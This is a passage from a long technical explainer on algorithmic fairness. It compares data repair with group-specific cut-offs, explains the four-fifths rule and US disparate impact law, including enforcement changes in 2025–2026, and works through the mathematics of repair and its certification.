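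The accuracy figures don't show which method is better, because repair usually left most of the gap in place. It also changed the share of people the classifier selected, from 42% to 59% in the Dutch data. Goethals and colleagues argue that a fair comparison has to hold such things constant, since most organisations have a roughly fixed number of places.

They also prove when reordering people within a group can be justified. Suppose women earn 10% less than men with the same education, and a model learns to give them scores 10% lower. A cut-off of 0.5 for men and 0.45 for women corrects the bias completely, because the model still ranks the women correctly among themselves. Separate cut-offs are enough whenever the biased scores keep each group's members in the right order. Changing that order makes sense only if the bias affects some members of a group more than others.

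In a larger study, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models, mostly on US census data. Setting separate cut-offs on the single most accurate model matched or beat every other method they tried, at every level of fairness. Earlier studies had often compared methods built on different underlying models, or had required exact equality from cut-offs but not from other methods. To fix the first problem, Cruz and Hardt took each fairness-trained model and chose new cut-offs for accuracy alone, which showed how good its underlying scores were. The study supports the general strategy of separate cut-offs, but it aimed for equal error rates instead of equal selection rates and didn't include the 2015 repair. Cruz and Hardt also note that, in theory, cut-offs are not always optimal for other ways of measuring error.

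Cut-offs may also help when an organisation has more than one goal. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) adjust a trained classifier by randomly mixing group-specific cut-offs. Their method approximately meets three fairness criteria at once, with close to the smallest possible loss of accuracy.

### When cut-offs make a gap worse

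A company has to estimate its cut-offs from data and can get them wrong. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) used data about crime, income, lending, health and education to test a widely used tool for setting cut-offs. The tool narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where it was originally above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was originally below 5 points.

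Four of the five failures with large gaps came from measuring the gap between the highest and lowest groups, however small those groups were. The COMPAS test data, for example, included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Once Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the cut-offs narrowed the gap in all four cases. The fifth failure came from choosing cut-offs on the same records that had trained the model. The model had memorised those records, so the cut-offs widened the gap from 24 to 36 points on new people. Choosing them on separate records brought the gap below 1 point.

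The failures with small gaps are harder to interpret. For farm loans, the gap in predicted defaults between types of business grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points. But the tool had raised the share of predicted defaults from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, and the ratio between partnerships and corporations moved closer to 1, from 0.65 to 1.04. In another lending data set, the poorest quarter of borrowers had been 2.8 times as likely as the richest to be predicted to default. The tool nearly equalised the rates by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, twice the real default rate. The tool was maximising a measure that gives defaulters and non-defaulters equal weight, so the cut-offs depended on that measure as well as on the fairness constraint.

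### Replies from supporters of repair

Only whoever controls the final decision can set separate cut-offs. A testing agency that sells scores to employers can repair the scores, but it can't set the employers' hiring rules. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) says that editing the data may also apply more widely, because many interventions made after that stage may not extend to decisions with more than two outcomes. Work cited by Divol and Gaucher has weakened that objection by extending the link between repaired predictions and optimal decisions to several outcomes.

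A more serious reply is that the theorem measures accuracy against labels that may be biased. Separate cut-offs can correct a bias that lowers every woman's estimate in the same way, but not one that affects only some women. If managers penalised career breaks only when women took them, a model that uses each applicant's sex will learn that penalty, and a lower cut-off for women will still leave those who took breaks ranked last among the women. A classifier trained on repaired data might do better if most of the applicants were men, because it would learn how breaks relate to the labels mainly from men.

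Sharma and Deshpande identify a case in which biased labels do less harm. If everyone's true probability of success is either at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 on the true probabilities select exactly the same people, so a biased sample can shift the cut-offs substantially without changing any decisions. Hiring and lending usually involve many borderline applicants, and such a shift would change the decisions about them.

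Lipton and colleagues reply that people at least know what an ordinary model is estimating, even if it was trained on prejudiced labels, and can then decide openly how far to depart from its estimates. The researchers also think policymakers could debate two cut-offs more easily than the settings of a fairness algorithm.

That openness is also a legal risk, because a written rule with a different cut-off for each group is easy evidence of disparate treatment. But a classifier may still apply different cut-offs when it isn't given the group. Wilms and Heitz examined a classifier that predicted high incomes without using sex and was trained to balance accuracy against the gap in selection rates. When they reconstructed its decisions, they found it had learned a lower cut-off for one sex and a higher one for the other. They ask whether the law should treat such a classifier differently from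 one that applies the same cut-offs openly.

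## The objection that the four-fifths ratio is the wrong target

Feldman and colleagues measured the gap in selection rates with the selection ratio, and took their threshold of 0.8 from the four-fifths rule. Critics object that federal agencies meant the rule only as a rough guide to which employers to investigate. They argue that a company that edits its data to reach 0.8 is aiming at a number that courts don't treat as the test of discrimination, and that can mislead when there are very few or very many applicants.

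### From California to the Uniform Guidelines

The 80% figure came from guidelines on employee selection that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission issued in 1972. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 had banned discrimination in employment but left employers unsure whether they could keep using tests that white applicants passed more often than Black applicants. Several federal agencies enforced the law, and they gave different advice about tests. In 1978 the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Justice and Labor agreed on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

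Under the Guidelines, an employer must show that a test is valid only if the test has an adverse impact. Showing this usually requires a technical study, so the agencies had to decide what counted as adverse impact. They would "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of it, and generally not a higher ratio.

Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, emphasise that the agencies called the four-fifths ratio a "rule of thumb" and allowed exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap could count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if few people had applied. The agencies also said the ratio was not meant for resolving individual complaints.

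Another exception concerned recruitment. Suppose a company hires 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of exactly 0.8. The next year it persuades 50 more women to apply and hires 50 women in all. It has hired more women than before, but their selection rate has fallen from 40% to 33%, and the ratio to 0.67.

Validation studies were complex and expensive, so employers had a strong incentive to keep their ratio above 0.8 and avoid one. This drew attention to the ratio, and scholars and advocates on all sides attacked it almost immediately.

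### The stages of a disparate impact case

Courts did not adopt the four-fifths rule as their test. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court observed that the rule had been no more than a rule of thumb for courts. A disparate impact case under Title VII instead has three stages.

First, the plaintiff must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. This usually takes statistics, and the result can depend on which population is used for comparison. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, give the example of firefighters in Brooklyn. A plaintiff could compare the share of women among them with the share in Brooklyn, where they serve, or in all of New York City, where the applicants come from. Some claims have failed because the plaintiff chose too broad a population.

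Second, the employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Under the Guidelines, it can do so by showing that test scores predict job performance, that the test samples the work itself (such as a typing test for typists), or that the test measures a characteristic important for doing the job well.

Third, even if that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it equally well with less disparate impact. The employer could not use a repaired test score as that alternative, because the law bans adjusting employment test scores by race or sex.

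A ratio below 0.8 is relevant only to the first stage and doesn't settle it. Raghavan and Kim conclude that such a ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. They cite *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a case about a hair test for drugs. More than 98% of Black police officers and more than 99% of white officers passed, so the selection ratio was about 0.99. A federal appeals court still found a prima facie case, because the difference was statistically significant.

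### Chance and the number of applicants

Raghavan and Kim use two firms to illustrate the main statistical problem. Each selects 30% of men and 20% of women, so both have a ratio of 0.67, but one considered 100 men and 100 women and the other only ten of each. If the smaller firm had selected one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated discrimination against men.

The smaller firm could not have passed the four-fifths test. It filled five places from two groups of equal size, so one group had to get at least three of them, and the best possible ratio was two to three. If the firm had drawn five names at random, women would have received two places or fewer half the time.

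A significance test measures how easily chance could produce a gap as large as the observed one. A common version divides the gap by its standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that luck alone would create:

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}\right)}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the groups' selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of applicants, and $p$ is the overall selection rate. If both groups really have the same chance of selection, a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors in either direction turns up about 5% of the time. Courts often use cut-offs of 10%, 5% or 1%. (The formula is only approximate for groups as small as ten, where Fisher's exact test is better.)

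| Women selected | Men selected | Selection ratio | Four-fifths rule | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.67 | fails | 0.5 |
| 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.67 | fails | 1.6 |
| 200 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.67 | fails | 5.2 |
| 4,100 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.82 | passes | 12.8 |

The last employer passes the four-fifths rule, but its gap of nearly 13 standard errors is too large to attribute to chance. If the selection rates had been equal, 4,550 women would have been selected, 450 more than actually were.

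Significance tests have the opposite weakness, because with enough applicants they detect gaps too small to matter. Suppose a company selects half of 10,000 men. The gap becomes significant at the 5% level once the company selects fewer than about 48.6% of 10,000 women, a ratio of 0.97. With 100 men and 100 women, the company could select 50 men and only 37 women, a ratio of 0.74, and the gap would not be significant. Hiring software can screen huge numbers of people, so a measure of the gap's size is useful alongside a significance test. Some courts ask whether a gap is large enough to matter in practice. According to Raghavan and Kim, courts may look at the four-fifths ratio for this purpose but often use other measures.

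Watkins and colleagues point out that the ratio also depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass a background check, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold. But 10% of women fail, compared with 2% of men, so women are five times as likely to fail.

### How a screening step became a definition

Watkins and colleagues argue that computer scientists treated one step in discrimination law as the whole, and even named the ratio "disparate impact" after the doctrine. They trace this to the 2015 paper, which defines a data set as having disparate impact if its selection ratio is 0.8 or less.

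They describe how the Guidelines were changed into this definition. The agencies would generally regard a low ratio as evidence, but under the definition it is conclusive. The definition also applies to any yes-or-no decision and any protected attribute with two values, while the agencies wrote about employment decisions and about race, sex and ethnicity.

The 2015 version also compares each group with the majority instead of the group with the highest selection rate, as the Guidelines require, and this can alter the result. Suppose an employer selects 60% of Asian applicants, 45% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.89 when they are compared with white applicants, which passes, but 0.67 when they are compared with Asian applicants, which fails. White applicants also fall below the four-fifths threshold under the Guidelines, with a ratio of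 0.75, but the 2015 version shows this gap only as a ratio above 1 for Asian applicants.

Watkins and colleagues also surveyed fairness toolkits and found that popular ones build in the four-fifths rule. In AI Fairness 360, for instance, a function named "disparate impact" returns the selection ratio. A developer who gets 0.85 may think the company has complied with the law, although a plaintiff could still show a significant disparity. A developer who gets 0.7 may edit a test that the employer could have defended without changes.

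The criticism of the name is hard to answer, though Feldman and colleagues did not claim that the ratio was the law. They noted that the Supreme Court has resisted a rigid formula for disparate impact, presented their definition as a generalisation of the 80% rule, and acknowledged the business necessity defence. But someone who calls a function in a toolkit may never see those caveats.

"Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact" writes the threshold as a variable, τ, which is set to 0.8 but can take any value. Anyone who finds 0.8 too lenient for a pool of 20,000 people could require 0.97 instead. This deals with objections to the particular number, but changing the threshold still doesn't account for sample size or whether the employer has a good reason for the gap.

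Full repair aims for a ratio of 1, so it barely depends on the threshold. If it achieved equal rates, the employer would also pass a significance test. The choice of 0.8 matters much more for certifying a data set, and for a company that repairs its data only enough to meet the threshold.

### Building a model to pass the test

Courts use statistical tests to review an employer's past decisions, and Raghavan and Kim accept that the tests can help diagnose discrimination there. They are more worried about developers who adopt a test in advance as the goal for a new model, because this affects how they build the model, creates poor incentives and encourages them to game the test.

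One problem is that the ratio depends on what share of each group a model selects, not on which people it selects. A model could pick the strongest men, choose women almost at random, and still have a ratio of 1. An employer using this model might then find that the women it hired performed worse, and wrongly conclude that women were less suited to the work.

The ratio may also change once the model is in use. A vendor might measure it on past applicants, while an employer's next applicants are a different mix. And if the vendor tries 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best ratio, that ratio is probably partly due to luck and will tend to be worse on new applicants.

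Employers can improve the ratio by changing who applies, without treating anyone better. An employer that selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.6. If it attracts 40 more men whom it would never hire, the men's rate falls to 36% and the ratio rises to 0.84, but no additional woman gets a job.

Repair avoids some of these problems. It applies a fixed formula rather than searching for a model with a good ratio. When it repairs a single score, it preserves the ranking within each group, so it can't reach its target by choosing women at random. But a company that raises the repair level λ until its ratio passes 0.8 is doing what Raghavan and Kim warn against, and it will probably stop at a gap that would be statistically significant in a large pool of applicants.

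Raghavan and Kim want developers to keep measuring selection rates, but also to run tests that become impossible once the model is screening applicants. For example, a vendor that tests its model on an employer's current staff may know how well each of them performs, and could check whether the model predicts performance equally well for men and women. After the model has screened real applicants, the employer never learns how the rejected ones would have performed.

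### Federal enforcement since April 2025

The agencies designed the four-fifths rule to guide federal enforcement, but the federal government has now largely turned against enforcing disparate impact law. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (White House, 2025), which declared a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*).

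The order directed every agency to give such enforcement a low priority, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). The order also called for a review of pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments that rely on the theory. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its own regulations under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money, arguing that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination.

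The department's June 2026 opinion on employment is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It proposes a reading of Title VII that would make every stage of a case harder for the plaintiff:

- The plaintiff would have to prove that the specific practice, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
- The employer would only have to show that the practice was a rational way to serve a valid business purpose.
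- The plaintiff would then have to prove that an alternative was equally effective, taking account of its cost.

The opinion treats aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements as presumptively job-related. The employer in *Griggs* failed to justify requirements of these kinds.

The office is mainly concerned that an employer who fears a low ratio has a reason to choose hiring methods for their racial results. It regards even a neutral method as intentional discrimination if the employer adopts it to change the racial balance. On that view, repairing data by race would be unlawful whatever ratio the employer aimed for. The opinion does not address age discrimination.

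Former EEOC leaders dispute this reading, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They argue that the Supreme Court has enforced both of Title VII's theories of discrimination for many years without finding a constitutional conflict, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine with AI in mind, arguing that civil rights law rightly judges any screening tool by whether it measures what the job requires.

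The Uniform Guidelines were still in effect when the opinion came out, but the EEOC plans to rescind them. It scheduled final action for November 2026, with the rescission taking effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). By October the agency had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC has said its decision would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines.

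The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which writes the rules for federal hiring, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations. The change took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, and has limited practical impact on private employers. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.

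On 6 July 2026 the EEOC also rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which had encouraged employers to act on likely adverse impact. Later that month the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Commissioner Kotagal defended collecting such data partly because disparate impact analyses depend on it, but the commission approved the proposal two to one. The agency also plans to stop requiring employers to keep records that allow selection procedures to be analysed by race, sex and ethnicity. An employer without such records could not calculate its own selection ratio. In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026).

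In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule in April 2026 removing the "effects test" from Regulation B, where it had stood since 1977. The bureau states in the rule that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on 21 July. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases soon afterwards.

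### Private lawsuits, states and cities

National Law Review points out that because Title VII itself is unchanged, rescinding the Guidelines would remove the officially accepted method of validating a test but leave employers exposed to claims from private plaintiffs and state agencies. Courts might keep using the method anyway, so an employer that threw away its validation studies could still need them.

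Private claims also survive in housing. A jury found a mortgage lender liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, and an appeals court upheld the verdict (Orrick, *Mortgage lender files writ of cert. with SCOTUS*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the lender's appeal in January 2026 (Orrick, *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case*, 2026).

In credit, however, it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a judgment for the defendants on one disparate impact claim, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026). The Chamber had asked the court to hold that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act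 allows no such claims.

The Supreme Court may soon say more about which comparison shows that a policy harmed a group. In October 2026 it agreed to hear a challenge to admissions at four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). Students in more affluent schools need higher test scores to enter the admissions lottery, and parents say the county designed this neutral-looking policy to admit fewer Asian American students. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students were not under-represented relative to their share of applicants, but the parents argue that this comparison is not enough. The parents allege intentional discrimination, but the ruling could also affect disparate impact in employment, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

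Some states and cities are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. National Law Review reports that a growing number apply their own disparate impact standards or require bias audits of automated hiring tools. But the 2025 executive order told the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, and Watson (2026), in *The Coming Collision*, argues that California's rules are vulnerable under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

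New York City's Local Law 144 directly uses the selection ratio. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent audit each year and publish a summary that includes an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. As in the Uniform Guidelines, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 has not broken this law, though the figure may help a plaintiff start a case under another law.

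## Does repair make selection rates equal?

Full repair of a single numerical score makes the groups' selection rates equal at every cut-off, as long as there are no ties and the company also repairs new applicants' scores. With several features, or with only partial repair, large gaps can remain. Feldman and colleagues offer a way to rule out such gaps before training a classifier, based on how well someone could guess people's group from their features.

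### The balanced error rate certificate

Suppose a company selects 60% of men and 40% of women. Someone who sees only its decisions could guess that everyone it selected is a man and everyone it rejected is a woman. The guess is wrong for 40% of the men and 40% of the women. The balanced error rate is the average of the two groups' error rates, so here it is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for guessing by coin toss.

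Now let β be the disadvantaged group's selection rate and $\pi_1$ the advantaged group's. The same way of guessing has a balanced error rate of

$$\frac{\beta + (1 - \pi_1)}{2} = \frac12 - \frac{\pi_1 - \beta}{2}$$

If the selection ratio β/π₁ is at or below some threshold τ, then π₁ is at least β/τ. Putting that into the formula gives

$$\text{balanced error rate} \le \frac12 - \frac{\beta}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

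A rule with a low selection ratio therefore always gives a fairly good way to guess people's group. So if nobody can guess the group from the features with an error rate this low, no rule based on those features can select at rate β and have a ratio of τ or less. For the four-fifths rule, this threshold is 1/2 − β/8, or 0.45 when 40% of women are selected. The company's decisions allow an error rate of 0.4, which is below the threshold, as expected for a ratio of 0.67.

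To certify a data set, Bob trains a classifier to guess the protected attribute from the other columns and compares its balanced error rate with the threshold. If he is unsure of β, he should use the lowest plausible value, because the threshold is then closest to 0.5 and hardest to pass.

The proof requires that no classifier can do better than Bob's, but he can only test the ones he has. Feldman and colleagues adapt a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to minimise an approximation of the balanced error rate, because finding the true minimum is computationally intractable. They note that better classifiers make the test more sensitive. A weak classifier can miss patterns that an employer's program would detect.

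### Stricter selection

*Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, by del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, restates the guarantee using total variation distance, $d$. This is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to the same event. "The classifier selects this applicant" is one such event, so if the groups' features are a distance $d$ apart, no rule's selection rates can differ by more than $d$. A rule that selects a share β of the disadvantaged group can select at most β + d of the other group, which means that

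$$\text{selection ratio} \ge \frac{\beta}{\beta + d} = \frac{1}{1 + d/\beta}$$

The lowest possible balanced error rate is (1 − d)/2, where d is the same distance. The best guess for each combination of features is the group in which that combination is more common.

The guarantee weakens quickly as selection becomes stricter:

| Disadvantaged group's selection rate | Guaranteed ratio if d = 0.05 | Guaranteed ratio if d = 0.01 |
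|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 0.17 | 0.50 |

These low ratios can occur. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women have the same distribution of scores, except that the top band contains 100 men and 50 women and the bottom band contains 50 more women than men. The distance is 0.05. If an employer sets a cut-off that lets in 250 men and 200 women, the ratio is 0.8. If the employer hires only from the top band, the ratio is 0.5.

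A certificate for one selection rate therefore covers higher rates but not lower ones. An employer might certify its data for hiring, where it selects 20% of women, and later use the same data to select 5% of them for promotion. The certificate would not cover the promotion decision, although Feldman and colleagues wanted certification to cover whatever a classifier might later predict.

Feldman and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many people from the protected group without hiring them. That lowers β and makes the test less informative. But it also lowers the company's actual selection ratio, so the tactic would help only against an auditor who never sees the hiring decisions.

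Another practical limitation, which *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* notes, is that such bounds reveal little about how much each feature contributes to the gap. A company whose data fail the test therefore still has to find out which features are responsible.

If $d$ is zero, the guaranteed ratio is 1 at every selection rate. Full repair would therefore guarantee equal selection rates if it made the joint distribution of the features the same in every group. Feldman and colleagues prove that repair does this for a single column, and then they repair each column separately.

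### Features repaired one at a time

Suppose a company records two features, each either low or high:

| | Low, low | Low, high | High, low | High, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Group B | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Half of each group is high on the first feature, and half is high on the second. Each feature already has the same distribution in both groups, so repairing the features separately changes nothing. But a rule that requires both features to be high selects half of group A and nobody from group B. The two features together also reveal each person's group, because their values match for everyone in A and differ for everyone in B.

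A standard linear support vector machine would miss this pattern. It gives each feature a single weight, and any weights that improve its predictions for some of these people worsen them equally for others. It does best by ignoring both features and putting everyone in the same group, which gives a balanced error rate of 0.5. If Bob relied on this classifier, he would certify the data set. Yet a simple hiring rule that gives one point for each high value and requires two points would be harmful.

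Real data rarely have such a stark pattern, but differences in correlation have a similar effect. Suppose two test scores each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The scores have a correlation of 0.8 in group A and are unrelated in group B, so their total has a standard deviation of about 1.90 in group A and 1.41 in group B. If the company requires a total of at least 2.83, it selects about 6.8% of group A and 2.3% of group B, a ratio of about one third. With a cut-off of 0, it would select half of each group despite the difference in correlation.

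In *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, Johndrow and Lum (2017) demonstrate this with 10,000 simulated people. The first feature is higher on average in one group. The second is a count that rises steeply with the first feature in that group but only slightly in the other group. After they adjusted each feature separately, a model's predictions for the two groups were closer together, but one group still had many more very high predictions. Adjusting the features in sequence, using a method described below, made the two groups' distributions of predictions nearly the same.

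Deleting a feature doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) describes a simulation in which two features together act as a "joint proxy" for group membership. Removing one of them and retraining the classifier increased the measured discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%.

Some researchers accept the risk. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) explains that separate adjustments don't make the features jointly independent of the protected attribute, but still uses them in its application. One reason to do so, Johndrow and Lum suggest, is that the columns remain easy to interpret. For example, a race-adjusted number of prior arrests can still be read as a number of prior arrests.

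### Partial repair

Geometric repair moves each value a fraction λ of the way to its fully repaired value. This brings the groups closer together, but a person's group can still be guessed from the repaired value if the distributions don't overlap.

Del Barrio and colleagues show that partial repair can leave the gap in selection rates unchanged. Suppose the scores in group A are spread evenly from 2 to 3, and those in group B from −3 to −2. Full repair spreads both groups from −0.5 to 0.5. At repair level λ, the lowest score in group A is 2 − 2.5λ and the highest in group B is −2 + 2.5λ. These two scores meet only when λ reaches 0.8. At λ = 0.79, a cut-off of 0 still selects everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

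When λ is above 0.8, the total variation distance is 5(1 − λ). To guarantee a ratio of at least 0.8 when the company selects 20% of the disadvantaged group, the distance must be at most 0.05, so λ must be at least 0.99. If the groups started further apart, at 10 and −11, their scores would not overlap until λ passed about 0.95.

Groups that overlap from the start can also have a large gap after substantial repair. In the invented SAT data, a repair level of 0.9 gives women a mean of 482.5 and men a mean of 467.5, with slightly different spreads. A cut-off of 475 then selects about 54% of women and 46% of men, a ratio of 0.85, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But with the same repair, a cut-off of 600 selects 6.5% of women and 3.4% of men, a ratio of about 0.52, which is far below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

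Del Barrio and colleagues propose random repair as an alternative. Each person receives their fully repaired values with probability λ and otherwise keeps the originals. If full repair makes the groups identical, any remaining difference comes from the unrepaired people, so the distance is at most 1 − λ whatever the original data. In the example with scores from 2 to 3 and from −3 to −2, λ = 0.8 reduces the distance to 0.2, while geometric repair at the same level leaves it at 1. A company that wants to guarantee a ratio of 0.8 needs λ = 0.95 if it selects 20% of the disadvantaged group, and 0.9875 if it selects 5%.

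Random repair also makes the effect on accuracy easy to predict, because a given classifier's error rate is a weighted average of its error rates on the original and fully repaired data. But the people who keep their original values remain easy to identify. At λ = 0.8 in this example, everyone with a score above 2 belongs to group A, so a rule that accepts only those scores selects 20% of group A and none of group B.

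### Groups of different sizes

Full repair relies on matching people at the same rank, which is awkward when one group has more members. Suppose two women score 40 and 70, and three men score 50, 60 and 80. Each woman represents half of her group and each man a third of his. The match with the smallest average difference in scores pairs the woman who scored 40 with the man who scored 50 and half the share of the man who scored 60. The woman who scored 70 is paired with the other half of that share and the man who scored 80.

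If each person must have a single repaired score, a natural choice is the average of the midpoints between their score and those of their matches. The women's scores are then about 46.7 and 71.7, and the men's are 45, 57.5 and 75. A cut-off of 73 selects one man and no women.

Del Barrio and colleagues solve this by splitting people into weighted copies, one for each match. Both groups then have copies at 45, 50, 65 and 75 with the same weights, so their distributions are identical. (Their method weights the averages by group size, but the principle is the same.) However, the woman who scored 40 now has one copy at 45 and another, with a third of her weight, at 50. A cut-off of 48 rejects the first and accepts the second. An employer must either hire her or not, so it would have to choose one of her scores by lottery.

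Feldman and colleagues' buckets avoid giving people several scores, but three men can't be divided equally between two buckets. With large groups, the imbalance is usually tiny. Johndrow and Lum raise a more lasting problem: the ranks observed in a very small group may not reflect the wider population. A repair learned from ten women may match their distribution to the men's perfectly and still give later female applicants the wrong distribution.

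### Categories and tied values

Any column that the company leaves unrepaired limits what the rest of the repair can achieve. If 40% of men and no women have "Husband" in the relationship column, the total variation distance is at least 0.4 however well the company repairs the other columns. A classifier could still create a 40-percentage-point gap in selection rates by selecting only the husbands.

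Converting categories to numbers doesn't solve this, because the 2015 formula can't separate tied values. Johndrow and Lum point out that a yes-or-no feature consists entirely of ties, so the formula leaves it essentially unchanged.

Their solution is to break ties at random. Suppose a data set has equal numbers of men and women, and 60% of the men and 30% of the women have a driving licence. Men without a licence occupy the bottom 40% of the men's ranks, and women without one occupy the bottom 70% of the women's ranks. The method gives each person a random rank within the range for their group and licence status, then looks up that rank in the distribution for everyone, where 55% have no licence. A man with a licence gets a rank between 0.40 and 1, so he has a 25% chance of falling below 0.55 and being recorded as having no licence. A woman without one has about a 21% chance of being recorded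 as having one. Afterwards, 45% of each group has a licence on record.

The method works for counts and for numerical columns with many ties, such as capital gains. However, it makes some people's records false, and two people who were identical in every respect may receive different decisions.

Ties may be one reason full repair can fall short in practice. In an example from MathWorks' *transform*, full repair by race of five census features, including capital gains, still left the selection ratio for Black people at 0.67.

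### New applicants

The guarantee applies to the data on which a classifier makes its decisions. If both groups' features have the same distribution in that data, any classifier will select the groups at equal rates, even one trained on unrepaired data. In their experiments, Del Barrio and colleagues train on the original features and repair only the test data.

Repairing only the training data gives no such guarantee, but researchers sometimes evaluate data-editing methods this way. *CausalPre* (2025) compares methods that edit the training data but make predictions on unmodified test data. This is convenient for a company that can't ask applicants for their group. But those methods aim for a causal standard of fairness, so the results can't show whether full repair would equalise selection rates.

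Even a company that repairs every new applicant's data can have a gap in selection rates if the population changes. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* learns a repair from a small research sample of census records and applies it to a larger archive. The repair reduced the dependence of age and working hours on gender about fourfold in the sample, but only about threefold in the archive. The two sets of records had different distributions before the repair, so a repair learned from the sample fit the archive less well.

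### Repairing all the features together

The most direct solution to the two-feature problem is to treat each person's features as a single point and move the points together. Del Barrio and colleagues move both groups to their Wasserstein barycentre. For two distributions, the squared Wasserstein distance $W_2^2$ is the smallest average squared distance that points must travel to turn one into the other. The barycentre is the distribution ν that minimises

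$$\sum_{g} w_g\, W_2^2(\mu_g, \nu)$$

where $\mu_g$ is the distribution of group $g$ and $w_g$ is the group's share of the population. With two groups of equal size, the method pairs each person in one group with someone in the other so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. Both people in a pair then move to the midpoint between them.

In the two-feature example, let low be 0 and high be 1. One matching with the smallest total distance pairs low-low people in group A with low-high people in group B, and high-high people with high-low people. The first pair moves to (0, 0.5) and the second to (1, 0.5). Both groups now have the same combinations of features, so no rule can separate them. However, the second feature no longer distinguishes anyone. Another matching with the same total distance would erase the first feature instead.

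Choosing the barycentre also limits the loss of accuracy. Suppose a small change in someone's features can't change their chance of a positive label by more than $K$ times the size of the change. Del Barrio and colleagues prove that the best classifier's error rate then rises by at most $2\sqrt{2}K$ times the square root of the average squared distance that repair moves people's features. The barycentre makes this limit as low as possible, though the actual loss may be much smaller.

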